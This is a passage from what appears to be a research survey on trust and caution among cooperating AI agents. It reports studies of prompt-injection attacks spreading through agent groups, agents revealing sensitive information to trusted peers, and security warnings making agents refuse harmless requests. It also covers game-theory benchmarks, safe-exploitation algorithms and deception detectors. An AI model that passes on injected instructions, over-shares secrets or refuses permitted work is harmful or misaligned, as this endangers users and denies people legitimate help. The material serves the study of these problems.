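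A neighbour that isn't hostile can still cause harm, because an attacker who takes it over can use it to reach every agent that relies on it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists the spread of malicious information and social engineering among the main risks when agents work together. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a filter between agents that treats every new claim as untrusted until earlier confirmed claims or a designated checking tool support it. Such a filter protects against ordinary errors as well as attacks, since both spread through the same messages.

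Some defences isolate an agent once it is flagged as suspicious. Even when the distrust is justified, the group loses whatever that agent was contributing. *SAIGuard* (2026) points out that this does the most damage when the agent is central to the group's work. If the suspicion was wrong, the isolation brings no benefit to offset the loss.

### The security tax

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of several defences. They simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents: a manager, a robot technician and five specialists. Once the agents had begun an ordinary research task, the experimenters sent one specialist a message meant to make the group wreck the laboratory. Agents that accepted the message often passed it on in their own words. A run counted as safe if no agent ordered the robot to do the damage.

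The team tried this 36 times with each of five OpenAI models under each of five conditions: no defence, and four defences used one at a time. Two of the defences were written instructions to watch for suspicious messages. The other two were false memories, which the team called "vaccines", of having received a harmful request and handled it safely. These memories contained no hint of the coming attack. In one, someone had asked the agent to send away the laboratory's microscope.

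A second experiment tested whether the defences also made agents refuse harmless requests. The team sent six odd but harmless requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories, again with every model and every defence. They report 5,400 trials, but the design they describe gives 4,500.

| Defence | Runs without disaster | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
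| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The written instructions made about 11 more runs in every 100 safe, but the agents also refused many more harmless requests. The false memories had no measurable downside. One of them was also the safest defence on average, but its lead over the written instructions is small enough to be due to chance.

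Whether a written instruction does more good than harm depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a group receives 1,000 harmless odd requests for every attack. For each attack, the simple instruction to beware prevents about 0.1 disasters and makes the agents refuse about 350 more harmless requests. The instruction is worth using only if a disaster is more than about 3,300 times as bad as one such refusal. That may well be true for agents at a plant that could poison a town, but it probably isn't for agents that book meetings.

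A plausible explanation for the difference is that a general warning makes an agent suspicious of anything odd, while an example shows it what an attack looks like. The warning would then resemble an offline learner's penalty on every unfamiliar action, however harmless. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the results for one version of GPT-4o fit it well. Both written instructions made all 36 runs safe, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with one and 16.7% with the other. The false memory of refusing also made all 36 runs safe, and acceptance stayed at 91.7%.

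Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent could refuse them all and still do its normal job. The models tested are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have published an exact replication on newer ones.

The closest substitute is a set of tests in *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one test, several agents fixed different faults in the same software. A written security warning had no detectable effect on how many faults they fixed when nobody was attacking. Another defence used a separate model to summarise the output of the agents' tools, so that hidden instructions wouldn't get through. It lowered the share of faults fixed by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries also lost useful information.

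A third defence, a monitor that checked each action, wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents tried again, and their success rate didn't measurably change. A false alarm does little harm when the blocked agent can retry a moment later, but it does more when the refused party is a neighbour who then makes other plans.

These tests measured routine coding, so newer models might still refuse unusual requests when warned. Studies of single models give some reason to expect this. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that very cautious defences often make models refuse safe requests, especially ones that contain alarming words. The size of the effect depends on both the model and the defence, so a warning that is harmless with one model may not be harmless with another.

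### What trust exposes

Trusting other agents also has a downside, which Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) examine in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In their experiment, one agent holds sensitive information and another asks it for help. For example, a project manager preparing a budget asks what the team costs. The total payroll is enough to answer the question, so an agent that adds names and individual salaries has revealed too much.

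The experimenters wrote 19 scenarios set in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony. They set the information holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 exchanges. The table gives the share of exchanges in which the holder revealed too much, with all four models running on the same software.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
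| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Some of this increase was built into the experiment, because the high-trust setting also included instructions to check requests less strictly and give more detail. Other design choices mattered about as much as trust. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of exchanges on one system for connecting agents and in 38% on another. That gap is as large as the average effect of moving DeepSeek from low trust to high.

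The benefit of the extra trust is unclear. Xu and colleagues say that it made tasks succeed more often, but the success rates they give for Llama, 5%, 22% and 71%, are the same as its exposure rates, and they give no separate evidence of a benefit. In some scenarios, success and exposure may be the same event. In one, a manager changes a warehouse code together with a trusted employee who knew the old code, so telling that employee the new one could be part of the job.

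They also tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. One splits a secret among several agents, so no single agent can reveal it. The other adds a guardian agent that checks replies before they are sent.

| Exchanges that revealed too much | No defence | Split secrets | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, low trust | 12% | 21% | 10% |
| DeepSeek, high trust | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| Llama, low trust | 5% | 15% | 9% |
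| Llama, high trust | 71% | 38% | 36% |

Both defences cut exposure by a fifth to a half when trust was high. Splitting secrets raised exposure when trust was low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to extra messages that their strict measure counts as slight exposure. They say the defences did little harm to task success but don't report success rates with the defences in place, so the results don't show that the defences preserve the benefits of trust.

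The payroll example suggests that agents can often cooperate without much trust. If the information holder gives only the total, the project manager can finish the budget and has no salaries to leak. Distrust becomes harmful when the other agent needs the sensitive item itself, such as an access code for an urgent repair. But the agents were also most careless with urgent and unexpected requests, revealing too much in 41% of those exchanges, compared with 20% when the other agent was openly impersonating someone.

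### Games in which cooperation averts harm

An agent that distrusts its partner may also turn down a joint plan that would prevent a disaster. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 stories about such decisions. In one, two hospitals are running the same drug trial, and each must decide whether to explain every risk to patients or hurry them into signing. Each story is structured as a simple two-player game, but the models aren't shown numerical payoffs. A model advises each side separately, without learning what the other side will do. The pair of choices counts as a success if it gives the two sides the highest total payoff.

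The models succeeded in 61% of stories. The last column below combines the success rates with the number of stories of each type.

| Game | Stories | Success rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 44% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 23% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 15% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 13% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | 6% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 0% |

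Chicken has the same structure as the island dispute described earlier. A side gains by pressing on if the other backs down, but a clash is the worst result for both. In the battle of the sexes, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

Caution prevents the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but usually leads to it in Chicken, where a cautious agent backs down. Failure to cooperate in the stag hunt is the best evidence of distrust, since self-interest alone can explain defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

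On average, both sides played safe in about 19% of stag hunts. In most of the remaining failures, one side cooperated and the other didn't. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Both cooperate in prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate in stag hunt | Both play safe in stag hunt | Identifies the type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 72% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 42% | 96% |
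| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 3% | 97% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 49% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 9% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved like a selfish agent that trusts its partner. It rarely cooperated when defecting had a higher payoff, but it usually did when cooperation was the best reply to cooperation. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, which looks like caution. It was willing to give up the gain from defecting, but often wouldn't risk relying on its partner. Grok 4.1 Fast rarely cooperated in either game.

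Misreading the game explains little of this. The strongest models identified the type of game at least 90% of the time when asked. Llama 3.2 3B almost never identified it, yet it reached the best outcome more often than most of the other models.

Cobben and colleagues also had a language model classify the written reasoning of four models. Arguments for maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was bad, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. This suggests that self-interest is the more important cause overall. But the comparison pools all the games, and the prisoner's dilemma accounts for the most failures. It also leaves out GPT-5.2 and Grok, which played safe most often in the stag hunt. Caution probably explains many of the stag hunt failures, which make up at most about a quarter of all failures.

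Playing safe can also be the right choice. Across all the models, each side cooperated in roughly 70% of stag hunts. With the payoffs used earlier for stag and hare, an agent should hunt stag only if its partner does at least 75% of the time. The payoffs in these stories vary, but in some, an adviser who knew how other models behave would have been right to recommend the safe option. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the most cooperative ones lost the most. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome in 88% of stories when it advised both sides, but in only 67% on average when another model advised one side.

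Reassurance can lead to more clashes. In some versions of Chicken, the experimenters told each side that the other had promised to back down or had signed a contract to do so. This removed the apparent risk of a clash, which had deterred models from pressing on. Many then pressed on, and clashes rose from 6% of stories to 26% after a promise and 38% after a contract.

Adding a trusted mediator was the most effective change across all the games, raising the success rate by 31 percentage points. The mediator told each side to choose the cooperative action, so some of that gain may come from models following instructions rather than trusting each other more.

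### What agents assume about strangers

A model's behaviour in these games can change completely depending on how the game is presented. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, but never did when Cobben and colleagues showed it only a table of payoffs.

*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article by Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives this kind of sensitivity as one reason why toy games are a poor guide to real conduct. The famous games probably also appear in models' training data, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may also cooperate only because it isn't good at pursuing a goal. Llama 3.2 3B, which cooperated often but could hardly tell one game from another, may be an example. If so, its good results are weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

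GT-HarmBench avoids some of these problems by using realistic stories, and it found signs that a model suspected a test in only 0.34% of the reasoning checked. But the models were advising someone else, and an agent that runs a plant and is affected by the result might choose differently.

Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents and then finding out how each affects the outcome when agents interact. One property is an agent's "baseline assumptions", meaning what it assumes about other agents when it lacks information about them. These assumptions affect both how easily others can exploit the agent and how many good partners it turns away.

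The article doesn't specify a test, but the two bets that earlier distinguished pessimism from a low estimate would provide one. Offer the agent a bet that pays 10 if a stranger does its share, and find the smallest certain payment, a, that the agent would take instead. Then do the same for a bet that pays 10 if the stranger fails, and call that payment b. If the agent follows the weighted formula,

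a = 10 × (1 − γ) × p

b = 10 × (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

where p is its estimate that the stranger will do its share and γ is its degree of pessimism. Solving for the two unknowns gives

p = a / (a + b)

γ = 1 − (a + b) / 10

| Agent | a | b | Estimate p | Pessimism γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects most strangers to do their share | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expects most strangers to fail | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 0 |
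| Expects most to do their share, but is pessimistic | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The test would need controls, including a bet with known odds to measure any dislike of risk. The choices should come up during ordinary work, where the agent bears the consequences, because a model's answers to questions about bets may not match what it does. If p and γ changed greatly with the wording, the model would have no stable assumption to measure.

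If they were stable, researchers could measure them before and after a change such as zero-sum self-play training or an added security warning. A warning that lowered p only for messages resembling an attack would be working as intended. One that raised γ for every stranger would probably cause refusals like those Peigné and colleagues found. The Cooperative AI Foundation still sees a use for simulated games at that point, to check whether agents with the measured properties get the results that researchers predicted.

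## Can an agent keep a guaranteed minimum and still cooperate?

In a stag hunt played once, an agent can't cooperate and keep its guaranteed minimum. With the payoffs used earlier, only hunting hare guarantees 3. An agent that hunts stag with probability x guarantees itself an expected payoff of only 3(1 − x), because its partner may hunt hare. Hunting stag 10% of the time therefore lowers the guarantee by 0.3 and adds only 0.1 to the expected payoff with a partner who hunts stag.

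Repetition makes the trade-off much more favourable. Suppose the same two hunters meet 1,000 times. The agent hunts stag until its partner has deserted it ten times, and hunts hare from then on.

| Partner's behaviour | Agent's total | Compared with always hunting hare |
|---|---|---|
| Never hunts stag | 2,970 | −30 |
| Always hunts stag | 4,000 | +1,000 |
| Hunts hare for nine rounds, then stag | 3,964 | +964 |
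| Hunts stag for 500 rounds, then hare | 3,470 | +470 |

The agent loses 30 points with the worst partner, or 0.03 a round, but gains almost 1 a round with a willing partner. It loses so little because the trial is short, and it can use what it learns in every later round.

An agent that strictly follows the maximin rule would still refuse, since the plan guarantees only 2,970 and hunting hare guarantees 3,000. Milder pessimists would often accept. Suppose there is a probability p that the partner always hunts stag, and that otherwise it never does. Under the weighted formula, the plan beats hunting hare if p is above 0.029/(1 − γ), which is about 6% at γ = 0.5. In a single hunt, an agent with γ above 0.25 never chooses stag, however sure it is that its partner will.

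### Three requirements for a learning agent

The ten-desertion plan is made for one game. In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed what an agent should achieve in any repeated two-player game whose payoffs it knows. Its average payoff should come within a small margin ε of a different target for each kind of partner:

| Requirement | Partner | Target | Target in the stag hunt |
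|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of a class the designer picks | Payoff of the best reply to that partner | 3.6 if the partner hunts stag 90% of the time |
| Compatibility | A copy of the agent | Lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on | 4 |
| Safety | Anyone | Security level | 3 |

The agent must hit these targets with probability at least 1 − δ in every game longer than some number of rounds, T₀.

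Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm for partners who are stationary, meaning that they choose with the same probabilities in every round. It opens with a strategy called BullyMixed, which earns the agent the most if the partner replies as well as it can. In the stag hunt, BullyMixed hunts stag, because the partner's best reply is to join in. In Chicken it presses on, because the partner's best reply is to back down. The whole algorithm runs as follows:

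1. Play BullyMixed for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Continue for a second period. Whenever BullyMixed has recently earned less than it should, switch with some probability to the best reply to the partner's past play.
3. Compare the partner's recent choices with its choices in step 1. If they are about equally frequent, treat the partner as stationary and settle on the best reply to its whole record.
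4. If they differ, keep BullyMixed if it has been earning what it should. Otherwise, play the best reply to the partner's last few choices and update it every round.
5. For the rest of the game, check the average payoff at regular intervals. If it has fallen clearly below the security level, play the maximin strategy until the next check.

The random switch in step 2 helps when two copies meet in Chicken. Both press on and clash until one switches and backs down.

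The algorithm meets all three requirements, but the proven T₀ grows with (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs. Halving ε therefore makes the required game eight times as long. In a tournament of 11 algorithms, with 200,000 rounds per game, it earned more than its rivals did against the same opponent, except when that opponent was the algorithm itself. BullyMixed did better in that case, because the algorithm always gives way when its opponent does not.

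In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent satisfy compatibility even if they get only 1 each, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Tit-for-tat would give them 3 each. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) sets a higher target, the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, this solution is mutual cooperation.

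### Risking only past gains

An agent can also pay for its risks out of what it has already gained. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, developed this idea for two-player zero-sum games. As Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain it, the player keeps a running balance, k, which starts at 0. In each round, one version of the method does the following:

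1. Find the best reply to a model of the opponent, and work out how far below the value of the game that reply could fall against the worst opponent.
2. If the possible shortfall is at most k, play the reply. Otherwise, play an equilibrium strategy.
3. Add to k the expected payoff of the strategy just played against the opponent's actual move, minus the value of the game.

Suppose Bob sometimes runs out of time in rock-paper-scissors and forfeits a point. Ann picks each move with equal probability, so she expects 0 against any real move and gets 1 from a forfeit. Each forfeit adds 1 to k. After a forfeit, if Bob seems to favour scissors, Ann can play rock for certain once, because she can lose at most 1.

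Lucky wins don't count towards k. If they did, Ann would win the first round a third of the time and then gamble the point. A clever opponent could take it back every time, so she would expect to lose a third of a point overall.

The same bookkeeping works outside zero-sum games if the security level replaces the value of the game, but in the stag hunt it never lets the agent hunt stag. Hunting stag requires a balance of 3, and hunting hare earns exactly the security level of 3, so k stays at 0. The two water plants on the river face a similar problem. Filling the reserve tank guarantees a plant 2 and earns it 3 if the neighbour leaves its own tank empty. A plant needs a balance of 2 to leave its tank empty for a day, which it would build up if the neighbour left its tank empty for two days. If both plants follow the rule, though, both fill their tanks every day, because each must wait for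 the other to leave its tank empty first.

A designer can solve this by giving an agent a small starting balance. With 30 points in the stag hunt, the agent can still withstand ten desertions, but now every joint hunt adds a point. This makes it more forgiving than the ten-desertion plan, which a partner who accidentally misses one hunt in 50 would exhaust in about 500 rounds. The balance tends to grow as long as the partner turns up more than three-quarters of the time. The agent still needs a model of its partner to know when to stop, because after 500 joint hunts its balance of 530 would let it hunt alone 176 times.

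Newer methods for zero-sum games also guarantee how much the player will win from a weak opponent, which Ganzfried and Sandholm didn't prove. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best of Both Worlds* that a player can keep its total expected loss to at most 1, however long the game, and still win in proportion to the number of rounds if the opponent is exploitable. The player mixes a small share of a learning algorithm into its safe strategy and doubles the share whenever the safe strategy does badly enough. If the player sees only its own payoffs, the safe strategy must use every action some of the time, so always hunting hare doesn't qualify. The guarantee on winnings also assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the player, but a partner who is waiting for the agent to hunt stag does.

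The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a model of its opponent to propose a strategy, then computes the most that strategy could lose against any opponent. It plays the strategy only if that loss is within a fixed budget, so a wrong model can reduce its winnings but can't push its worst-case loss over the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, it won 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for enough evidence before playing a full counter-strategy. A player that used the same evidence but randomised between safe play and full exploitation exceeded the budget 13.6 times over.

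That budget applies to each hand separately, which would be too strict for the stag hunt. An agent allowed to risk 0.03 in each round could hunt stag only 1% of the time, and would gain only 0.01 a round with a willing partner. The ten-desertion plan sets the same limit on average, but lets the agent use the whole allowance at the start and then commit to the partner.

For games that aren't zero-sum, Damer and Gini proposed a method called Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety. The agent uses its confidence in a prediction of its partner's behaviour, and the amount of risk its designer will accept, to decide how much to rely on that prediction.

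### Cooperating with people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested whether a learning agent could protect itself and still cooperate. They first had 25 existing algorithms play one another in a wide range of two-player games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. S++ ranked first at every length, both in average payoff and in its worst relative result. That worst result covers only the partners in the study, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum against others.

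S++ switches between 13 simpler strategies. One is the maximin strategy, and others propose a way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it considers achievable, and picks only among strategies that might reach it. After following a strategy for m rounds, it updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds

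Suppose the aspiration in the stag hunt is 4, λᵐ is 0.9 and the partner never hunts stag. The aspiration falls to 3.6, then 3.24, then 2.9. Hunting hare, which is worth 3, becomes acceptable only after the third drop, so the agent doesn't become cautious until it has been disappointed.

Crandall and colleagues counted a round as mutual cooperation if the players chose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over their security levels. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but it reached that outcome with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with one another.

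The researchers then let the algorithm exchange messages from a fixed list, such as proposals and threats. The new version, S#, announced its plans and took its partner's proposals into account. They tested it in three studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

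Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. People broke off successful cooperation more often than S# did, and many didn't keep their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# without these two habits.

A promise can't raise an agent's guaranteed payoff, but it can shorten the trial period, and players who exchanged messages established cooperation sooner. A follow-up article, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails with people when it can't talk to them. These experiments used small two-player games with full information, and they predate today's language-model agents, which can negotiate freely.

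### Partners who remember early caution

Hunting hare for a while as a precaution and trying stag later can be a serious mistake. Some partners hunt stag until the agent first hunts hare, then never hunt stag again. Against such a partner, an agent that opens with hare gives up 1,000 points over 1,000 rounds, while opening with stag risks only 3 points.

In other games no opening is right for every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which one partner cooperates only if the agent always chooses its first action, and another only if it always chooses its second. After a single wrong choice, either partner switches permanently to a safe action. Cooperation yields 2 a round and the safe action yields 1. An agent that can't tell the partners apart can do no better than pick an action at random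 and keep to it, which yields 1.5 on average against each. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such partners may seem unrealistic, but they think an agent might well retreat to a "safety" strategy when its partner's first moves surprise it. A pessimistic partner could easily retreat in this way.

They also proved that forgiveness isn't enough. A forgiving partner eventually responds equally well to a given action if the agent commits to it for good, whatever happened before. But the partner can keep increasing the time the agent must wait to see that response, so the agent never finds out which commitment is best. In a game where both players get 1 for choosing the same one of N options and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has some forgiving partner against which it falls short of the best fixed choice. The proven shortfall approaches 0.06 a round when N is 3 and 0.32 when N is 10.

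Ordinary learners can cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose the partner expects the agent to keep hunting stag at the same rate as it has so far, and joins once that rate reaches 75%. If the agent begins with stag, the partner soon joins. If the agent hunts hare for the first 100 rounds, it must then hunt stag alone for 300 rounds, giving up 900 points. Even after four rounds of hare, it would have to hunt stag alone 12 times, more than the ten-desertion plan allows.

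Agents have better prospects with partners whose memories fade. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's regret as how much more it could have earned with another policy, given how its partner would have reacted to that policy. The usual measure assumes that the partner would have made the same moves, so defecting against tit-for-tat looks like a missed opportunity. Liu and colleagues proved that an agent can't reliably keep its average regret near zero against partners who remember everything. It can do so if the influence of old events fades fast enough, though one version of the result relies on solving a very hard optimisation problem. In their experiments, agents that minimised this kind of regret reached more cooperative outcomes in the stag hunt.

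*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) describes an agent that stops cooperating when its average payoff so far falls below a threshold and resumes when the average recovers. A partner who has defected can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent some extra payoff. Against a partner that learns to serve its own interests, the agent eventually gets at least the payoff from mutual defection, but it has no such guarantee against a partner that aims to destroy value.

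### The last round

A trial is worth less when few rounds remain. If the agent hunts stag once to test a new partner, a willing partner brings it 1 in each of the n rounds left, and an unwilling one costs it 3. The trial raises the expected total if the chance that the partner is willing is above 3/(n + 3):

| Rounds left | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

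Two stag hunters who already cooperate can keep cooperating even if they know when the game ends, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium even in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in the last round, so the players can reason backwards to defecting from the first round, as in the centipede game. Liu and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Benoit and Krishna: if a single round has only one equilibrium, playing that equilibrium in every round is the only equilibrium with credible threats when the game is repeated a finite number of times.

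This reasoning threatens cooperation more than it threatens the guarantee. A player who has gained 2 a round from mutual cooperation for 99 rounds can lose 1 in the last round and still easily keep the guarantee. But a partner who reasons back from the last round to the first will defect from the start, and the agent's trial of cooperation will fail.

### Rising stakes

A partner may also cooperate only until it can gain more by defecting. Suppose an agent and its partner have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, so each is 200 points above its security level. The next round has payoffs 100 times as large. By defecting, the partner gets 400 points instead of 300, but it loses 2 points in every later round if the agent then stops cooperating. The partner therefore gains overall by defecting if fewer than 50 rounds follow.

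A running balance protects the agent here. Being exploited would leave it 100 worse off than defecting, and its balance of 200 covers that. If the payoffs were large enough that it could lose 300, it would refuse to cooperate in that round. An agent that only counted betrayals would treat a betrayal in that round like any other and fall below its guaranteed minimum.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise notes that many methods that adapt to an opponent's past play are vulnerable to deceptive opponents. A partner's good record at low stakes is poor evidence of how it will act at high stakes, because its incentives have changed.

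The agent can refuse the large transaction only by defecting. If the partner would have cooperated, the agent gets 1,200 points in that round instead of 900, but it loses 2 points in every later round if the partner then stops cooperating. In that case, refusing leaves the agent worse off overall if more than 150 rounds remain. If the players can divide the large transaction into 300 ordinary ones, neither has to risk more than 1 point at a time.

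### A loss too large to average away

All these methods assume that the agent can absorb its largest possible loss and keep playing. If one desertion in the stag hunt lost the agent 3,000 points instead of 3, a single failed trial would wipe out the points from 1,000 rounds of hunting hare. The running balance wouldn't permit the trial either, because the agent could never save 3,000 points without first taking the risk.

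Smaller losses can also be too large for an agent with limited reserves. Sørensen's *Repeated zero-sum games with budget* studies players who keep playing until one of them runs out of money. Maximising the expected payoff of each round may then be a mistake, and the best strategy can depend on how much a player has left. An agent that must shut down after losing 6 points can't continue after a second desertion, even if ten desertions would be a small loss over 1,000 rounds. The designer therefore has to base the stake on how much the agent can lose and still continue. No number of later rounds makes up for irreversible harm, such as a poisoned water supply.

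## Can pessimism be limited to harms that cannot be undone?

An agent loses only 4 when a neighbour fails to do its share, and later savings can make up the loss. The agent could therefore go by expected payoffs in such cases and assume the worst only about irreversible harm, such as poison in the water supply. It would refuse a cleaning procedure that might let poison into the mains, but it would split the load with the neighbouring plant whenever it thought the plant was more than 40% likely to do its share.

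### Caution about chosen questions

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests making an agent pessimistic about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and risk-neutral about the rest. The designers supply statements labelled as truths or lies. Many rules for telling truths from lies will fit the labels, and the agent treats a statement as a lie if any plausible rule classifies it as one.

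Cohen applies the same idea to a puzzle by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in which an AI guards a diamond. People watch videos of the vault and label each one by whether the diamond is there, and a "reporter" learns to match their labels. One reporter that fits the labels passes on what the AI knows about the diamond. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say, so it misses a theft hidden from the camera. Cohen would train several reporters and raise the alarm if any reports the diamond missing, which works as long as at least one passes on what the AI knows.

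When the agent has few labels, many rules fit them, so it withholds harmless statements. A wrong label, however, can eliminate the correct rule, and the agent may then lie because no remaining rule forbids it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label honest or strategically deceptive. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may look deceptive, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner believes. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned only to respond to the name. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be playing a role, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be sincere. Labelling statements the model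 knows are false, rather than deceptive intent, is closer to what Cohen needs, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

For the water plant, the question would be "Could this action do harm that nobody can undo?" Nobody can cause disasters to collect examples, and people can learn little about small risks from an uneventful record. A plant with a 0.3% daily risk of disaster would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one.

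### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

When the agent gets a separate signal for harm, selective pessimism can be a practical algorithm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that repeats a task many times and must keep an expected safety cost below a limit. The agent must also know one policy that is strictly safe. Each time, it does the following:

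1. Estimate the reward and the safety cost of every action from past trials.
2. Add a margin for error to both, so that little-known actions look more rewarding and also more dangerous.
3. Keep only the policies whose expected cost, margin included, is within the limit.
4. Follow the one with the highest estimated reward.

The agent follows the known safe policy until the data are good enough for step 3. With high probability, it never follows a policy whose true expected cost is over the limit, and its total loss of reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of repetitions. The loss is larger when the known safe policy's expected cost is just under the limit, because the agent then has little room to experiment.

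This rule gives an untested neighbour a bonus for being untested, whereas an offline learner would penalise it. But the limit applies to an average. Suppose the town tolerates two hours of cloudy water a week. The usual routine causes at most 1.2 hours, and the agent can't rule out 81.2 hours if it relies on the neighbour. It may then rely on the neighbour in 1% of weeks, since 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 81.2 = 2. This is a sensible way to learn about cloudy water, but it would be terrible if the risk were poison, because a single trial could do permanent harm. Plaut and colleagues point out that work of this kind also assumes periodic resets, which are impossible once a town has been poisoned.

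The limit may also be uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) lets designers choose a cautious or a generous estimate of it. Even with the generous estimate, total violations grow more slowly than the number of repetitions, which suits harms that people can repair.

### The first deal with a new partner

Without a separate harm signal, the agent must rely on general pessimism, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events then becomes an obstacle to a first deal. This argument, which Cohen and Hutter do not state, is derived from their theorem.

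Let E be the agent's first agreement to share water with the neighbour. If the agent's pessimism β is high enough, its worst case probably includes the rival model in which reward ends forever after E. The deal's pessimistic value is then 0, while working alone has a positive value, so the agent itself never makes the deal.

The agent's mentor might make the deal. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its mentor's policy is to make the deal and a 60% chance that the neighbour is reliable, its rule for deferring gives the mentor about 9% of steps (with payoffs scaled so that 10 becomes 1). The agent hands over the whole step without asking about the deal, so the mentor has to notice the opportunity and take it. If the mentor would never deal with a stranger, a corollary of the theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never will either.

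Once the mentor has made the deal, a single good outcome refutes the rival model, which predicts no reward. But other rival models remain, in which reward ends at the first deal with a different plant or the first deal during a drought, so each new kind of deal may require the mentor again.

The number of deals the agent blocks depends on β and on how simply each event can be described. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.5, and each extra bit needed to describe an event halves the weight of the rival model. The bit counts below are made up for illustration.

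| Unprecedented event | Extra bits | Rival's weight | Rival must be in the set if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal with any plant | 4 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| First deal with this neighbour | 8 | 0.0020 | 0.998 |
| Untreated water enters the mains | 12 | 0.00012 | 0.99988 |
| First large deal with this neighbour in a drought | 20 | 0.0000005 | 0.9999995 |

At β = 0.9999, the agent is sure to avoid both letting untreated water into the mains and making the first deal with its neighbour. No value of β guarantees that it avoids the disaster without also guaranteeing that it avoids the deal, because which events it is sure to avoid depends on how simple they are to describe, regardless of how much harm they do. Changing β could separate the two only if the disaster were simpler to describe than the deal.

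### A limit on the chance of catastrophe

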